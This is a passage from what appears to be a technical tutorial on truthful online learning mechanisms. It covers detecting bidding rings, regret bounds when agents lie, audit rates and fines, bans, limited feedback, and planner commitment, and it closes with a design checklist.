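Bidding rings are common enough to plan for. Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, identified about 1,000 Japanese construction firms whose bidding was inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won close to a fifth of the public projects in the data. The evidence came from auctions in which every first-round bid was above a secret reserve price, so the firms had to bid again. The lowest bidder in the first round nearly always stayed lowest, even when the runner-up's first bid had been only slightly higher, which is unlikely unless the firms had agreed on a winner.

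Those firms were dividing up contracts, not steering a learner. The test with unused bids also works against a ring that wants to steer the learner, because members have no reason to shade bids that do not count.

### Agents who lie to do harm

A penalty does not deter a rival firm or a vandal willing to lose money, but the planner can instead bound the damage. Suppose objectives lie between −1 and 1, reports are false in C rounds fixed in advance, and B is the scheme's regret bound when everyone is honest.

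1. The Hedge bound holds for whatever reports arrive, so on the recorded reports the best candidate beats the planner by at most B.
2. In each false round, the record may show the planner ahead of that candidate by up to 2, which can hide 2 of regret in the honest rounds. Regret over the honest rounds is therefore at most B + 2C.
3. In the false rounds themselves, the planner really can fall short by up to 2 each, which adds another 2C.

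The total is at most B + 4C. If attackers wait to see each day's candidate before deciding whether to lie, the honest rounds are no longer a fair sample of the planner's draws, and a similar calculation gives B + 6C. For revenue between 0 and 1, the two figures are 2C and 3C.

The same bound limits the harm from a few patient buyers. If 1,000 buyers each come 30 times and lie whenever they like, C is at most 30,000 and the extra regret is at most 90,000, or 0.09% of T. This assumes the remaining buyers stay honest, which they have reason to do as long as the liars do not react to them.

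Sellers who see only whether each buyer buys are more exposed to false signals. Even when every buyer has the same value, one false refusal can make a binary search permanently rule out that value. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) adapts the search to an adversary who falsifies at most C sale signals. Before halving an interval, the seller posts both of its ends as prices. A refusal at the lower end or a sale at the upper end indicates an error, and the search goes back one step. Once the interval is narrower than 1/T, the seller keeps checking both ends until the answers have agreed C + 1 times, and charges the lower end from then on.

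If the seller knows C, regret is of order C + log T. If not, the seller checks the upper end with a probability that falls over time, and regret is of order C + log² T. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* also explains why any deterministic seller must lose an amount proportional to C. Suppose the value is either 1/3 or 2/3, and for C rounds the adversary makes the second buyer look like the first. In each of those rounds, a price above 1/3 earns nothing from the first buyer, and a price of 1/3 or less gives up at least 1/3 on the second. The two losses add up to at least C/3, so one of them is at least C/6.

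*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) aims for the same kind of bound when prices depend on features of each sale. Hedge doesn't need the repairs or an estimate of C, because it receives every bid and no single bid changes it much.

### When audits can replace the lottery

Some reports concern facts that a planner can check, such as a home address or the number of processors a job used. Suppose the planner audits each report with probability a and fines a liar f. The condition for honesty then becomes

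$$\lambda\beta + a f \ge 16\eta\alpha.$$

In the running example, auditing one report in 1,000, with a fine of 1 ($10) for a false report, lets the planner drop the lottery and raise η to 0.00000625. The regret bound falls from 3.9% of T to 0.26%, but this takes about 100,000 audits. The audits must be accurate, because honest agents may stay away if they risk a fine. The dairy can't use this method because it can't verify a baker's value.

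*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how sharply behaviour can change with the audit rate. In its model, a principal pays out benefits, publishes how often it will audit each kind of claim, and assumes that claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it. In one example, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and a false high claim carries a fine of 4. A claimant entitled to 1 who claims 2 gets 2 − 4p on average, where p is the audit probability, and so earns more by lying if p is below one quarter. Just above one quarter, nobody lies and the principal's payoff is about 1.875 per claimant. At exactly one quarter, everyone may lie, and the payoff is 0.25. A planner should therefore set the audit rate slightly above the calculated threshold.

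The agency does not need to know the mix of claimant types. Running Exp3 over a short list of audit policies gives it regret of order m√(T log m) per claimant for m types and T rounds, even if the mix changes arbitrarily from round to round. But the model assumes that claimants consider only the current round, whereas a claimant who returns could lie now to make the agency audit less later.

Where the planner cannot impose fines, it can exclude liars from later rounds. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that gives one resource per round to whichever of K agents reports the highest value, and can pay to learn the winner's true value afterwards. If the planner audits with probability p and bans anyone it catches lying, an agent does best by reporting honestly when its expected future gains are at least 1/p. With four agents, a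 million rounds and p = 1%, the planner makes about 10,000 audits and loses at most 1,200 in total value.

An adaptive version audits more often as the end approaches, because agents then have less to lose from a ban. It has an equilibrium with a loss of at most K², or 16 here, and the number of audits grows only as log T. The planner benefits when agents are patient, because a ban deters them more. The guarantee requires each agent's values to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover arbitrary sequences of values.

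### Seeing less than the full reports

Hedge's regret increases only slightly if a round's objective function arrives late. Each missing round shifts Hedge's probabilities by at most η/2, which adds at most η to its regret per round. A delay of 10,000 rounds therefore adds at most about 0.8% of T in the running example.

A seller who sees only purchases loses much more, partly because the revenue estimates described earlier give great weight to sales at rarely posted prices. A seller who explores 5% of the time among five prices may post some of them only 1% of the time, so one sale can add 100 to a score instead of 1. To keep the same limit on influence, η must be 100 times smaller, which raises the learning term of the bound from 1.9 million to about 190 million, nearly twice what the seller could earn.

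Second, the honesty proof requires that a lie change only one entry of the record, but here a lie can change more than one. When the seller records only purchases, Tom's later entries depend on the prices he faces even if he is truthful, and Rosa's lie changes those prices.

Huang and colleagues use noise to solve the second problem, though at the slower rate described earlier. Buyers in their scheme answer honestly unless the price is within ε of their value, which means within $1 for a $10 item and ε = 0.1.

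If no agent returns, purchases alone can be enough to learn from. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Brüstle, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2026) studies a broker who offers one price to a new seller and another to a new buyer in each round, and learns only whether both accepted. For arbitrary values, regret against the best fixed pair of prices grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. Sublinear regret is possible here, unlike in the bilateral trade problem mentioned at the start, because the broker is compared with fixed pairs of prices and not with every truthful mechanism. Seeing the two answers separately would not improve the rate.

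For a million rounds, however, the logarithmic factor in the proved bound is about 460, so the bound exceeds the most the broker could earn.

### Planners who cannot bind themselves

Every guarantee so far assumes that the planner follows the announced procedure to the end. The planner will be tempted to deviate, because the lottery loses money each time it runs and the planner can see from the honest bids exactly how much more each buyer would pay.

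Suppose a buyer in the running example gains $5 a day at the current price and fears that the seller will one day use her bids to charge her full value. A lie costs her only about an eighth of a cent, so she does better to lie if honesty raises her chance of losing $5 even once by more than about 1 in 3,700. The small penalty therefore keeps her honest only if she trusts the limit on her influence.

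A buyer cannot easily check whether the seller is really running lottery rounds. Even if the seller is honest, a buyer who comes 50 times has a 62% chance of never meeting one. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of seeing none falls below 0.01%, so an outside auditor with the full log could detect a seller who had stopped running them. A seller can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its random numbers before the run and reveal the numbers afterwards, so that anyone can verify the draws.

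The problem changes if the planner cannot commit to its rules. Huang and colleagues cite separate work on sellers who cannot commit, in which each price must be the seller's best choice given what it has learned so far. In the experiment by Buehler and colleagues, sellers who could revise their prices earned less, which suggests that a lack of commitment reduces earnings. Bans also require commitment, because the planner may want to lift a ban if the agent caught lying would make the best use of the resource.

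### An unknown number of rounds

The planner uses T, the number of rounds, to set η and λ. A wrong guess for T affects regret but not honesty, which depends on the ratio of η and λ. The table shows what happens if the seller plans for 100 million rounds.

| Rounds actually played | Regret bound with the planned η | Regret bound if T had been known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | No useful guarantee | 39% of T |
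| 10 million | 21% | 12% |
| 100 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 billion | 1.9% | 0.4% |

Overestimating T is worse than underestimating it, because the learner then moves too slowly to find a good price before the run ends. A planner who doesn't know T can start with a block of 10,000 rounds and double the length each time, discarding the record and resetting η and λ at the start of each block. A lie then affects only the block in which it is told, so the honesty proof applies to each block. The regret bound is about 3.4 times what it would be with T known, or 13% of T after 100 million rounds. The shrinking step size described earlier avoids the restarts.

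### A checklist, in order of use

1. Confirm that the planner will see full reports and can score every candidate on them. If it sees only purchases, use a method built for that.
2. Check that each candidate is truthful in a single round, for one person with several accounts as well as for one account.
3. Decide how to verify identities, and count each person's rounds across all accounts.
4. Estimate α for the most patient person, and multiply it by the size of the largest ring worth guarding against.
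5. Find a commitment mechanism and work out β, or establish that audits can verify the reports.
6. Choose a low estimate of T, compute η and λ, and express the regret bound as a share of T. Reject the design if a fixed rule chosen by an expert would probably lose less.
7. Simulate the scheme with agents who look for profitable lies, and with some who lie at random.
8. Publish the parameters, and arrange for an outsider to verify the random draws.
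9. Run the scheme with a group of agents whose reports the learner never uses, and compare their reports with everyone else's.
10. If the two groups differ, raise λ or lower η before looking for culprits.
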